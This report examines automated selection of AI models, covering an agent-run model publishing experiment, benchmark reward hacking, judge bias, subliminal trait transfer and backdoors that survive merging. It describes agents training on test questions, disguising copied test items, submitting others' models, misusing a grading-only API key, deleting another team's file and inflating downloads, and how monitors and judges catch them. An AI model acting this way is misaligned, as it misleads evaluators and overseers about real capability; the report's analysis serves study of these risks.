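These are sensible rules for a small software business. They favour improving on products that already have users over making something new, which suits an agent that is better at ordinary post-training than at inventing methods. But demand for a type of model didn't easily transfer to Horizon's versions. Its zero-shot classifiers got 3,700 downloads in the whole experiment, roughly a thousandth of what the leading model gets in a month.

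### Did people use the models?

Download counts alone are weak evidence of use. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the Hub counts requests for particular files, so a model split into many files isn't counted many times. But according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the figures are not adjusted for repeat downloads by the same user. Counts of unique downloaders are an add-on for Enterprise Plus customers.

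Wuhrmann and colleagues at first suspected that many of the downloads came from programs that index the Hub, or from Horizon itself. They then searched GitHub and found 143 repositories (software projects) that use Horizon's models. They also found 18 models on the Hub that other people had made by fine-tuning, compressing or otherwise altering Horizon's, which together had another 2,400 downloads. Three people posted questions on the models' pages, about languages, licensing and long documents. Another person wrote to the researchers at an email address found in credentials that had leaked into the project's code history.

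Two research papers compared Horizon's injection guard with its rivals. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu found that the guard led on both of the paper's tests for agents, after training on similar inputs. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob tested guards on attacks hidden in legal contracts. Horizon's guard was the best at separating attacked contracts from clean ones, but it was mostly detecting that someone had edited the document and couldn't tell whether the edit was hostile.

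Patronus Studio, a competitor that publishes its own injection guard, also responded. It added Horizon's tests to its documentation, compared its model with Horizon's, and improved its models until they matched Horizon's in the researchers' own evaluation. Patronus might have made those improvements anyway, but the comparison shows that it had noticed Horizon. An automated breeding program probably influenced which models another developer bred.

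This is good evidence that Horizon had real users, but it doesn't show how many. The 55,000 downloads average about 385 per GitHub repository, and a single project whose automated tests fetch the model from the Hub eight times a day would produce 392 in seven weeks. But a search of GitHub misses private software, so there may be many users whom nobody has found. If models that nobody has any reason to use were published in the same weeks, their downloads would show how much of the traffic comes from indexing programs.

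Horizon's models received only 36 likes in total, while Hessling's single merge had 111 likes and 47,100 downloads. This doesn't necessarily mean that people valued Horizon's models less, because a developer who installs a punctuation tool has less reason to return and click "like" than a hobbyist who enjoys trying new chatbots.

### Did Horizon cheat?

An agent trying to raise its downloads could download its own models. To check, Wuhrmann and colleagues had two other language models, Haiku 5.5 and Luna 6, read every action that Horizon took. These monitors found that Horizon had downloaded its own models on six occasions, for 42 downloads in all, or less than 0.1% of the total. They may have missed a few, but downloads were also high on many days when Horizon was asleep and had no jobs running.

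The researchers also checked whether the models were as good as Horizon claimed in its documentation. Horizon often describes a model there as the best of its kind or close to it, which is easy to claim by choosing favourable tests or weak competitors. The researchers found no evidence that Horizon had done either.

The best evidence comes from a release on October 7. Horizon trained four versions of a small injection guard and released the one that did best on its validation set, examples kept aside for choosing between versions. It noted that this version was the weakest of the four on the tests whose results it would publish. Horizon was more careful here than Darwin and TrainExplorer, which pick the version with the best published scores. Doing the same would have made the guard look better but the scores less trustworthy.

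Wuhrmann and colleagues then used another language model, MiMo V2.6 Pro, to write new tests for four of the model families. Horizon's models were often the best for their size. Horizon had released them before the tests were written, so it couldn't have trained them on the questions. However, both the tests and some of the training data were written by language models, so Horizon's models may do somewhat worse on text from real users.

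### Help and interference

The researchers answered 13 tickets and sent Horizon seven messages, mostly in the first three days, while they were setting up the experiment. They did not step in after October 22.

Some of their interventions were mistakes. On September 24, they copied Horizon's models to a second account to study them without adding to the download counts, but accidentally left the copies public. Horizon soon found the copies. The second account's description called it a lab experiment, so Horizon concluded that a research lab was running it, not a startup. In mid-October, they answered one of Horizon's tickets by wrongly saying that Horizon-Labs was a different company. Horizon may have behaved better if it suspected that it was part of an experiment, so the small number of self-downloads is slightly less reassuring.

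The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *Claude开AI工厂* (2026), lists some other problems. Another agent briefly shared Horizon's account and posted comments promoting its models, and a software fault on October 22 made Horizon wake up late. The researchers estimate that their own activity added at most 50 downloads. It is harder to say how many people found the models through the promotional comments. (新智元 also blames Horizon for the public copies and the wrong answer, but Wuhrmann and colleagues describe both as their own mistakes.)

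None of these problems could plausibly account for most of the downloads. A more serious limitation is that there was only one run, with one agent and one account. Another run might have chosen different products or missed the demand for injection guards.

### Downloads as a selection criterion

The programs in earlier sections select models by test scores. Download counts have one clear advantage over test scores because they depend on whether anyone wants the model. A model can be bred to score very well on a test of no practical interest.

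Downloads are a poor way to choose between two versions of the same model. If a new version replaces an old one under the same name, software that always loads the latest copy will download it whether it is better or worse. A test can compare two versions in minutes, while download counts take days to build up and reflect timing and publicity as well as quality.

Horizon used download counts to help decide which family of models to work on, and validation scores to decide which of the new candidates to release. In a breeder's terms, downloads influenced which families had more offspring, and validation scores determined which offspring survived.

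Downloads may also depend on how a developer presents a model. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 66,909 models on the Hub, measured 31 features of each, and trained a program to tell the popular ones from the rest. Given one popular and one less popular model at random, the program ranked the popular one higher about 86% of the time. Its most useful clues included the length of the documentation, the length of the metadata and the number of code examples. Longer documentation may attract users, but developers may also write more about models that are already popular. If longer documentation does attract users, an agent has an unusual advantage, because it can write good documentation with almost no effort.

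The choice of small models may also have helped. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of figures Hugging Face published in August, reports that models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads. It also reports that 1.5% of repositories receive 99.2% of downloads, so most models get very few, and 55,000 downloads is a good result for a new account.

Past work also affects today's count. Horizon worked less each week, yet its daily downloads kept rising, which Wuhrmann and colleagues call their most surprising finding. This is not very strange, because a developer who builds a punctuation model into a product may keep downloading it for months, and new users add to the old ones. A high count in November might therefore reward Horizon for something it did in early October. Wuhrmann and colleagues describe the growth in total downloads as exponential,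 but seven weeks is too short to rule out slower growth. Total downloads would also curve upwards if daily downloads rose by the same amount each week.

### How much did the feedback matter?

People who publish models have always looked at what is popular and made more of it. In Horizon's case, software did this, and no person chose any of the 38 products. Unlike in the automated systems described so far, adoption affected what the system bred next.

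It is less clear how much difference following the downloads made. On September 23, before it had any useful download counts of its own, Horizon wrote: "A new, unknown account earns downloads fastest with small, practical, drop-in models." Nearly everything it did later fits that sentence, so its basic strategy came from what Opus 5.5 already knew and the goal the researchers had set. It used the later counts mainly to decide which products deserved more work. To measure the counts' effect, researchers could run two copies of the agent, show one the real counts and the other the same counts shuffled among its models, and see which earned more downloads.

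Horizon was also not a closed loop by the definition used here, because developers decided between releases whether to download its models, and those decisions affected what it worked on. AC/DC ran without any human decisions between generations, but it had no users. Horizon's downloaders were outside the project, and most of them probably didn't know they were influencing a breeding program. A few may have been coding agents, which The AI Wire reports are becoming a direct source of traffic on the Hub.

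The researchers supplied the goal, the computing power, the accounts and the subscription to Claude. They monitored Horizon throughout for signs of misbehaviour and could have stopped it at any time. Horizon also depended on many people outside the experiment, including those who made mmBERT, the public datasets and the two larger models that helped with its training data.

Unlike in a merging program, a later model didn't need to inherit its weights from an earlier one, because Horizon could start each new model from mmBERT again. The later model could still inherit training data, code and lessons about what users wanted, all of which Horizon kept from one project to the next.

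The downloads selected among the models Horizon released, but Horizon itself did not evolve. The same Opus 5.5 made the decisions throughout the experiment, with more notes to work from by the end. 新智元 calls the experiment a first step towards AI that improves itself, but a punctuation model can't train other models, and nothing Horizon released went back into Claude.

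## What does an automated selector favour that nobody asked for?

A selection program keeps whichever variant scores highest. The score alone doesn't show whether the variant won through the ability the designer wanted, through luck or through a trick, and it leaves out everything the test doesn't measure. A person who looked at the winner might notice a problem, but without that check the winner becomes a parent and may pass the fault to the next generation.

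### Agents that cheat on the test

Reward hacking means raising a score in a way that defeats the purpose of measuring it. On PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues caught several agents training on the test questions. MiniMax M2.5 put all 448 questions of the science test GPQA into its training data ten times and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. Claude Opus 4.6 made its copying harder to spot. It pasted test problems into its scripts, in one case after renaming the functions. It also looked up which questions its model had got wrong and wrote training examples to match.

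Kimi K2.5 failed several times to train a Qwen model, then submitted Alibaba's finished version instead. GPT-5.1 Codex Max generated training data with an OpenAI key that it was allowed to use only for grading. It had noted the restriction two and a half hours into the session, but broke it after several more hours of failed training. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could see. This looks more like forgetting than deceit, but it has the same effect on the score.

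An audit of the agents added later to the benchmark produced 23 flags. Opus 4.6 had 12 in 84 runs, eight of them on the Python test HumanEval. Kimi K2.5 broke the rules on four tests, GPT-5.3 Codex had one substantive flag, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had earlier trained repeatedly on function-calling test questions, but this may have been an honest mistake because the public dataset keeps those questions in a section named "train".

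Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, which leads Rank and colleagues to suggest that more capable agents are better at finding exploits. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. All five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. CyberScoop reports that the institute found no link between cheating and capability, and that its researchers suspect the cause is how developers train the models.

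Newer measurements also count against a simple link with capability. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The rates below come from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

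| Model | Runs with cheating, % | Chance of at least one cheat in 25 runs, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 | 18 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1 | 65 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 | 88 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 | 99 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 | almost 100 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 | almost 100 |

The last column uses simple arithmetic to show why selection makes rare cheating matter more. Suppose a program runs an agent 25 times and keeps the model with the highest score. If cheating runs always outscore honest ones, a cheating run wins whenever the batch contains at least one. At Opus 5.5's rate of about one cheating run in 25, about two winners in three would come from cheating. The real figures for agents that train models could be much higher or lower, since Gray Swan's scenarios don't involve training models and a cheat doesn't always win.

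The judge that audits PostTrainBench runs is an agent running on GPT-5.1 Codex. It reads the code from each run and decides whether the run used test data and whether it used a forbidden model. A run caught cheating is given the untrained model's score, so it does worse than a run that improved the model even slightly. If such a judge caught nine cheats in ten, the 65% in the table would fall to about 10%. However, the instructions printed in the paper don't include a check for misuse of the OpenAI key, so an agent could misuse it and still pass.

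A program that bred the training agents as well as their models would also select for cheating that is hard to detect, because agents whose cheating the judge missed would keep their high scores and have more descendants.

Agents don't always inflate a metric when they can. Horizon, which ran on Opus 5.5, could easily have inflated its download count, but Wuhrmann and colleagues found almost no self-downloads. This was a single run, but a long one, and the result fits the low rate in the table.

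### Winning by luck

A selection program can also pick the wrong model even when no agent cheats. *GeNeX* (2026) calls this validation overfitting, where a model does well on the questions used to choose it but badly on new ones. It explains that every additional check against the same questions is another chance for a model to score high by accident.

Suppose 100 candidates can each answer exactly half of all possible questions, and a program tests them on a random 200. A typical candidate's score will be off by about 2.8 percentage points. But the program keeps the candidate with the highest score, and that score will be about nine points too high on average. Real candidates share parents and tend to be lucky on the same questions, so the winner's error is usually smaller.

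The merging system EvoGM is a good check because Jiang and colleagues report scores both on the questions that guided the search and on 1,000 others. The table shows how many points the evolved model gained over the base model.

| Test | Gain on selection questions | Gain on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Graph problems | 26.0 | 25.3 |
| School maths | 24.0 | 27.9 |
| Harder general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 15.8 | 1.7 |
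| Avoiding common misconceptions | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Knowing when not to answer | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Knowledge crosswords | 2.0 | 8.2 |

On average, nearly four fifths of the gain survived, so most of it was real. The failure on MMLU-Pro is probably due to a small sample. All the selection scores for that test are multiples of one seventieth, which suggests it had only 70 selection questions, while the others had 200. The search found a merge that got 30 of them right, compared with 19 for the base model. On new questions, that merge scored 22.4%, slightly below an ordinary weighted merge that had done much worse in the selection round.

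Mencattini and colleagues, who score merges on small samples to save computing, offer a mathematical guarantee. If every candidate's sample score is within ε of its score on the full test, then the best sample score is within ε of the best full score. This is correct, but it requires the error to be small for every candidate at once. They also state a version that only requires each candidate's error to be small on average. That version fails in the example of the 100 candidates, where the average error is 2.8 points but the winner's score is nine points too high.

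The usual remedy is to keep some questions out of the search, as Horizon did when it chose which versions to release. Gray Swan keeps its test items unpublished so that they stay out of training data. *Evolutionary Model Merging with MergeKit* (Goddard, 2024) advises users to write their own selection tasks instead of optimizing for leaderboard scores.

If a program checks every generation against a private test and drops the models that do badly, it favours models that suit those particular questions, even if no model ever trains on them. Public leaderboards have the same problem with human developers, who submit model after model and see the scores. When Hugging Face replaced the tests on its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2024, some models moved by as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*. The new tests were also harder and covered different skills, so gaming the old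 tests explains only part of the change.

### Losing what the score leaves out

A merged model can really improve on the test used to select it and still be a worse model. *Fine, I'll Merge It Myself* (2025) describes searches for ways to merge three parent models with 13 billion weights each, one specialized in maths, one in code and one in following general instructions.

| Model | General knowledge | School maths | Python (HumanEval) |
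|---|---|---|---|
| Best parent on each test | 53.4 | 64.2 | 38.4 |
| Ordinary weighted average | 55.1 | 57.1 | 18.9 |
| Search on general knowledge only | 55.3 | 33.8 | 16.5 |
| Search on knowledge, maths and code | 54.8 | 66.8 | 24.4 |

The search on general knowledge beat the weighted average by 0.2 points on its own test but lost 23 points in school maths. Another search, which used only the general model and looked for layers to repeat, gained 1.3 points in general knowledge but lost about half of the model's HumanEval score. A program that used only the general-knowledge scores would count both as improvements.

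Searching on all three skills at once produced the best overall average and a higher maths score than the maths parent's. Song and Zheng recommend using several criteria for general-purpose merges, because a single score doesn't show the decline in instruction following that often comes with gains in specialist knowledge.

But the search measured coding with a different set of short Python problems, not HumanEval. The merge nearly matched its best parent on that set (31.8 against 33.4) but was 14 points behind on HumanEval. Some of that gap may be noise, because HumanEval has only 164 problems and its scores can shift a lot after small changes to a model. Still, if performance on a second test of the same skill can fall this far undetected, skills with no test at all are at greater risk.

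### When a language model is the judge

Creative writing and medical advice have no answer key, so automated programs usually have a language model mark them. PostTrainBench uses GPT-5-mini for both. In AC/DC, the model that writes the open-ended tasks also marks the answers.

Language models tend to prefer their own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rate summaries of news articles. The models tended to rate their own summaries higher than human readers' judgements justified. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to recognize its own writing, its preference for that writing also grew, which suggests that recognition causes some of the bias.

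Familiarity may be the more basic cause. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models overrate text they would have been likely to write, whoever wrote it. Such a judge would also favour its close relatives. If a breeding program used a Qwen model to judge a mixed population, the Qwen fine-tunes might gain an advantage unrelated to quality.

The bias extends to AI writing in general. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito and colleagues had models choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a language model. The models picked the AI-written description more often than human readers did. Length also affects models' judgements. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues changed only how wordy one model's answers were, and its win rate with a GPT-4 judge ranged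 from about 23% to about 64%. A statistical correction for length removed most of that difference.

Some self-preference is justified, since a strong model's answers are often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated justified from unjustified self-preference by using questions with answers that a program could check. Strong models often favoured their own answers because those answers were right. They also tended to favour their own wrong answers, though reasoning at length before judging reduced this. Favouring wrong answers matters more in a breeding program, because it helps faults that the judge shares with the candidates survive selection.

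### Retraining on the chosen outputs

A small bias can have a large effect if each generation learns from the outputs that a judge picked in the last one. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out the mathematics in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their setup, a model produces several outputs, a person picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. If r(x) measures how much people like output x, and they choose from a very large number of outputs each time, the probability of x changes from one round to the next by the rule

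pₜ₊₁(x) ∝ pₜ(x) · exp(r(x)).

Each round multiplies the probability of every output x by a factor that depends on its reward r(x), which measures how much people like it, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After t rounds, the factor is exp(t · r(x)), so even slight preferences compound. The average reward rises, and the model's outputs gradually concentrate on whatever people like best.

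Here is an example with two possible outputs, A and B, where the model starts out writing each half of the time. It produces two outputs, and a person picks one. If the two differ, the person picks A 60% of the time. If p is the current share of A, the next model's share is

p′ = p + 0.2 · p(1 − p).

A mild preference for A almost eliminates B within twenty rounds, even though 40% of individual choices go against it. A's share is 55% after one round, about 60% after two, 89% after ten and nearly 99% after twenty. The chance that two random outputs differ falls from 50% to 20% after ten rounds and to less than 3% after twenty.

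Suppose the judge is a language model instead of a person. People consider A and B equally good, but B is written in the judge's own style, and the judge picks it 60% of the time. The same formula applies with the letters swapped, so B's share reaches 89% after ten rounds. Someone reviewing the judge's decisions one at a time wouldn't find a bad one, because either output was acceptable. If people slightly preferred A and the judge slightly preferred B, the model being bred would still end up writing B almost every time, though a weaker bias would take more rounds.

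Fresh data from outside the loop limits this. Ferbach and colleagues show that the model stays closer to its starting point if every training set includes some real data. In the original example, if half of each round's data came from the original even mixture, A's share would stop rising at about 55%.

Human judges also reward things that they wouldn't ask for. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with their mistaken belief over a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. It said one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

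Human votes can also produce lucky winners. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, before releasing Llama 4. These errors can occur without automation, but automation can make them more consistent, because a single judge model applies the same bias thousands of times a day, whereas different people's biases partly cancel out.

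### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model's output can carry traits that neither a person nor a judge could find by reading it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers that consisted of numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. Before fine-tuning, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time. Afterwards, it did so more than 60% of the time.

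Harmful traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. One teacher had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists, but its student still gave malicious answers to almost 10% of a set of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation shows why a common starting point matters. Suppose both start from the same weights, and training has moved the teacher by a small task vector Δ. For the prompts in the student's training data, let the matrix J describe how the outputs change as the weights change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference,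 its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between the two movements is

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or, at worst, sideways, whatever the prompts are about. With a different starting point, J is different too, and this argument no longer works.

The argument covers one small step and doesn't show that any particular trait will transfer. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) traced the effect to a few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Rewording the prompts usually suppressed the effect, so it seems fragile, at least for simple preferences.

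Horizon was probably safe from this problem because it used Qwen and Gemma models to label data for mmBERT, which has a different starting point. The risk would be much higher in a program that let its best model write training data for the other models in its population, because models in a breeding population usually share a base model. A teacher chosen for its maths score might pass on some other trait, even if a filter removed every suspicious sentence from the data.

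### Faults that pass through merging

Merging can pass on traits without a hidden signal because the child gets part of its parent's weights directly. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects safety in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, by merging models that refuse dangerous requests with specialists that often comply. Common merging methods passed on both the specialists' skills and their willingness to comply.

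A deliberate attack can be worse. In *BadMerging* (2024), Zhang and colleagues planted a backdoor in one image model and designed it to survive merging. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so a selection test without the trigger would not reveal it. An attacker could upload such a model and wait for other people to merge it.

Merging can also weaken a backdoor. Arora and colleagues (2024) found in *Here's a Free Lunch* that merging a compromised language model with others often removed most of the backdoor's effect, even if some of the others had backdoors of their own. This makes sense if each parent has a different fault, because a plain average of four models keeps only a quarter of a change found in only one. A search may undo this protection, though, by giving a faulty parent a larger share if that parent also scores well.

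Something similar happened on Hugging Face's original leaderboard, where people did most of the selecting. MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, listed high-ranking merges descended from two models that had trained on test questions. At the time, every model with 7 billion weights that ranked above a certain merge appeared to be contaminated. One was a merge of a merge, two generations away from the original contamination. *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* describes how questions from a test of truthfulness also got into two popular training sets, and from there into models and their merges. The developers of the later merges may not have known, but contamination raised the scores, so contaminated models were more likely to become parents.

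### Putting safety in the score

Hammoud and colleagues propose treating safety as one more skill for the search to preserve. Their method generates dangerous requests with suitable refusals, along with questions from the specialists' subjects, and searches for merge settings that do well on both. The resulting models kept most of the specialists' skills and were much safer than ordinary merges. Any program that already scores its candidates could add this with fairly little extra effort, and it works for the same reason as the search on knowledge, maths and code.

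A search that rewards refusals may favour a model that refuses too much, so the safety score must also include harmless requests that sound dangerous. A judge model usually decides whether an answer is safe, and it has its own biases. The score also covers only the behaviours that somebody thought to test, so it misses most backdoors and any trait that a model picks up unnoticed from its training data.

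Records of a model's ancestry can reveal some problems that tests miss. MichaelKarpe identified the contaminated merges from the parents their developers had listed, without running any tests, and Hugging Face then flagged them. An automated program could do the same if it recorded all of each model's parents and training data, and it could then remove all descendants of any model found to be faulty.

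## Who or what decides which published models spread?

A model's merits and faults spread beyond its maker only if somebody else adopts it. The AI Wire reports that 85.6% of the models on the Hub have been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total. The rest can spread through use, when people or programs run the model, or through reproduction, when somebody makes a new model from it. A model can be used heavily but rarely reproduced, or the reverse.

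### How people find a model

The Hub lets visitors filter models by task, language and licence, and sort them by likes, downloads or recent popularity. Someone who wants to punctuate transcripts might sort by downloads, read the documentation of the first three results and try one. They make the final choice, but software has narrowed the options to three. Software also compiles some lists of recommended models. An automated pipeline produced *AI Trends 2026-07* (2026), a selection of models and papers with a score for each, and rated the Chinese model GLM-5.2 "hot".

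Sorting by downloads favours models that already have many downloads. According to The AI Wire, none of the 25 most downloaded models came out in 2026, and 13 date from 2022. Likes go to newer models, and only one model is in the top 25 on both measures.

An extreme case is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that search software uses to compare texts by meaning. It had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, or about 85 a second, but has only 5,156 likes. People can't be making a fresh choice that often. Most of these downloads probably come from servers and automated tests that fetch the model whenever they start, because a programmer wrote its name in the code, perhaps years ago. So even if nearly all downloads were automated, people might still be deciding which models spread.

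### How much of the Hub's traffic is automated?

No one has published the share of Hub downloads or uploads that comes from agents and scripts. Delangue (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, wrote in April that most of the company's usage now came from agents, but he gave no number and didn't explain what he counted as usage.

Hugging Face labels requests from coding agents that use its Python library and publishes each agent's share. In June 2026, Claude Code made 24% of the labelled requests, Codex 20% and Cursor's command-line tool 10%. Another 38% came from agents that the system didn't recognize. These figures are shares of agent traffic, without totals, so they don't show how much of the Hub's traffic comes from agents.

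The only hint of scale is a remark that agents had made tens of millions of requests by early July. In the same year, all-MiniLM alone averaged about 220 million downloads a month. The comparison is rough because not every request is necessarily a download, and the labels don't cover agents that contact the Hub in other ways. Still, it suggests that coding agents directly account for only a small share of downloads.

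There is even less data on uploads. Hugging Face counted about 2 million new repositories (models, datasets and small apps) in the first ten months of 2026, or one every 13 seconds. Nobody has published a count of those uploaded by programs.

Qwen is the most popular family of parent models. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, growing by 180 to 210 a day, while Fortune (2026) gives Alibaba's own count of more than 300,000. Many of the derivatives are conversions to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. The AI Wire reports 28,531 of these conversions, 54 of them published by Alibaba's Qwen team. Conversion is easy to script, so programs may well produce a large part of them. But a converted model is nearly the same as the original, usually at lower precision, so counts of derivatives overstate how much new variation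 the Hub produces.

### Routers

A router is a program that receives each request and passes it to one of several models. In *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, 龙 cites a June 2026 report by the bank UBS that describes routing as a main way for companies to cut their AI bills. These companies keep the most expensive models for complex reasoning, important code and long documents, and send simple tasks to cheaper ones.

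A router can follow fixed rules or predict how well each model will do. In a simple predictive version, it picks the model with the highest value of

v·p − c,

where p is the predicted chance of a correct answer, c is the cost and v is what a correct answer is worth. GLM-5.2 has a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5. An answer of 2,000 tokens therefore costs about 0.9 cents from GLM and 10 cents from Claude. If a correct answer is worth $1, the router should pick Claude only when its predicted chance of success is at least nine percentage points higher. With invented chances of 95% for GLM and 97% for Claude, the request goes to GLM. With 60% and 80%, it goes to Claude. Nobody compares the models for either request, though a person probably set v and decided which models were on the list.

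It is hard to tell how much of the market routers decide. 龙 reports that the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, all came from Chinese developers. But customers there can either name a model or let a router choose, so the ranking isn't good evidence of routers' influence.

Answering requests doesn't change a model's weights, so use produces descendants only indirectly, for instance if the revenue pays for a successor or if popularity attracts people who fine-tune the model. Use is less likely to fund a successor when the model is open-weight. A closed model's developer normally earns money when customers use it and can spend that money on the next version. If the licence allows it, any company can host an open-weight model and keep the revenue, so a router could send the model millions of requests without its developer earning anything.

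### Coding agents that need a component

When a user asks a coding agent to add a search function to a website, the agent may choose a model and write its name in the code, and the user may never notice. Every server that runs the website may then download the model, and those downloads carry no agent label because the coding agent is no longer involved. One decision by an agent can therefore lead to thousands of downloads that look as if a person chose the model.

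There seems to be no published study of how coding agents choose models. Delangue says Hugging Face regularly sends 10,000 queries to popular coding agents and records how they use and mention its tools. A similar study could ask agents to build the same product many times and record which models they install. Agents might favour older models, which appear more often in their training data, although an agent that searched the Hub first could find newer ones. The success of models from 2022 doesn't settle whether agents favour older models, since old code written by people would also keep those models in use.

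Agents can also publish things for other agents, but publishing doesn't create demand. Ye et al. (2026) studied EvoMap, a network where agents share assets for reuse. In their data, which cover 1.5 million assets and 128,000 agents, 98% of the assets were never reused. EvoMap isn't a model hub, so the percentage may differ for models.

Choosing a model as a base for fine-tuning gives it descendants, but installing it as a component doesn't. Horizon, the agent that followed its download counts, made most of its 38 models from mmBERT, so a single agent's choice gave mmBERT about 20 or more descendants.

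### A round on Affine

Bittensor is a network that pays people in cryptocurrency for work such as training models. It consists of many subnets, each with its own task and rules. Participants called miners submit work, and validators run software that scores it. The network pays miners according to the validators' combined scores. In combining them, it gives more weight to validators with more currency at stake and trims scores far from the consensus.

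Affine, or subnet 120, is a contest for reasoning models in which each challenger has to beat the reigning "king". *Affine SN120 mining harness*, a miner's guide with scripts from August 2026, covers a full round:

1. The miner downloads the king and has a larger teacher model answer about 4,000 prompts from the contest's public collection.
2. A script fine-tunes the king on those answers and saves a version every 150 steps.
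3. The script tests several versions on two GPUs, for $5 to $8 each. The promising ones go through a rehearsal of the real contest on eight GPUs, for about $33.
4. The miner uploads one version and submits it. Each account key allows only one submission ever, and the scripts leave this decision to a person.
5. A validator runs the challenger against the king on the same prompts, which it draws using a code that miners can't know in advance. The challenger wins if its average lead is above 0.02 and also more than three standard errors.
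6. The winner becomes king, and the next miners train on it.

The contest has no answer key. The teacher has already written an answer y to each prompt, and the challenger writes some reasoning z. The first part of the challenger's score is

log P(y | z) − log P(y | no reasoning),

where P is the probability that the teacher assigns to its own answer. If the challenger's reasoning raises this from 20% to 40%, it scores log 2, or about 0.69. A second part does the same with the challenger's own probabilities, with a cap. The contest therefore selects models whose reasoning leads to the teacher's answers, including any wrong ones.

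When the guide was written, 4 of 271 submissions had won. Longer training didn't necessarily help. One miner won with the version saved at step 300, but the same miner's version from step 1,500 never won.

The contest was still running many kings later. In *sn120-62dfb322fdce*, tastegarden describes a challenger tested against the 36th king. The documentation labels it experiment 1032 and lists related runs with different training lengths and learning rates, which suggests a scripted search. Miners also merge models. The recipe for *sn120-ring-r34-3085* adds 0.85 times the reigning king's task vector to 0.3 times another model's. It also includes two sampling settings that the validator's software picks up automatically, so a challenger can gain an advantage from its settings as well as its weights.

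On Affine, being chosen leads directly to offspring, because a miner has to beat the king to get paid and the king is the obvious model to start from. A lineage can go on for dozens of generations with hardly any ordinary users. tastegarden warns that the challenger isn't a general chat model, and the Hub showed 158 downloads in a month, some of which may have come from validators and rival miners. By contrast, all-MiniLM can have billions of downloads whether or not anyone builds new models from it.

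Software makes most of the choices on Affine, but people can change what it chooses. In early August, a change to one of the contest's limits retroactively made two earlier losers kings. The prompt collection also grew from 9,871 to 18,384 prompts, to stop miners from training models to memorize it.

TAO Daily's *AFFINE (Subnet 120)* describes a plan to connect the contest to ordinary use, in which another subnet, Chutes, serves Affine's models to customers and the revenue funds more development. If this worked without anyone deciding how to spend the money, a router that sent more requests to an Affine model would indirectly fund that model's descendants. Showing this would require evidence that customers' payments, and not just newly issued tokens, sustain the training.

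It is also unclear how good the resulting models are. TAO Daily's *Affine-I Just 'Benched' Qwen3-32B across Several Benchmarks* reports that a week of competition produced a model that beat Qwen3-32B on most tests. But Qwen3-32B dates from April 2025, and a comparison with the model the miners started from would better show what the contest added.

### Other tournaments

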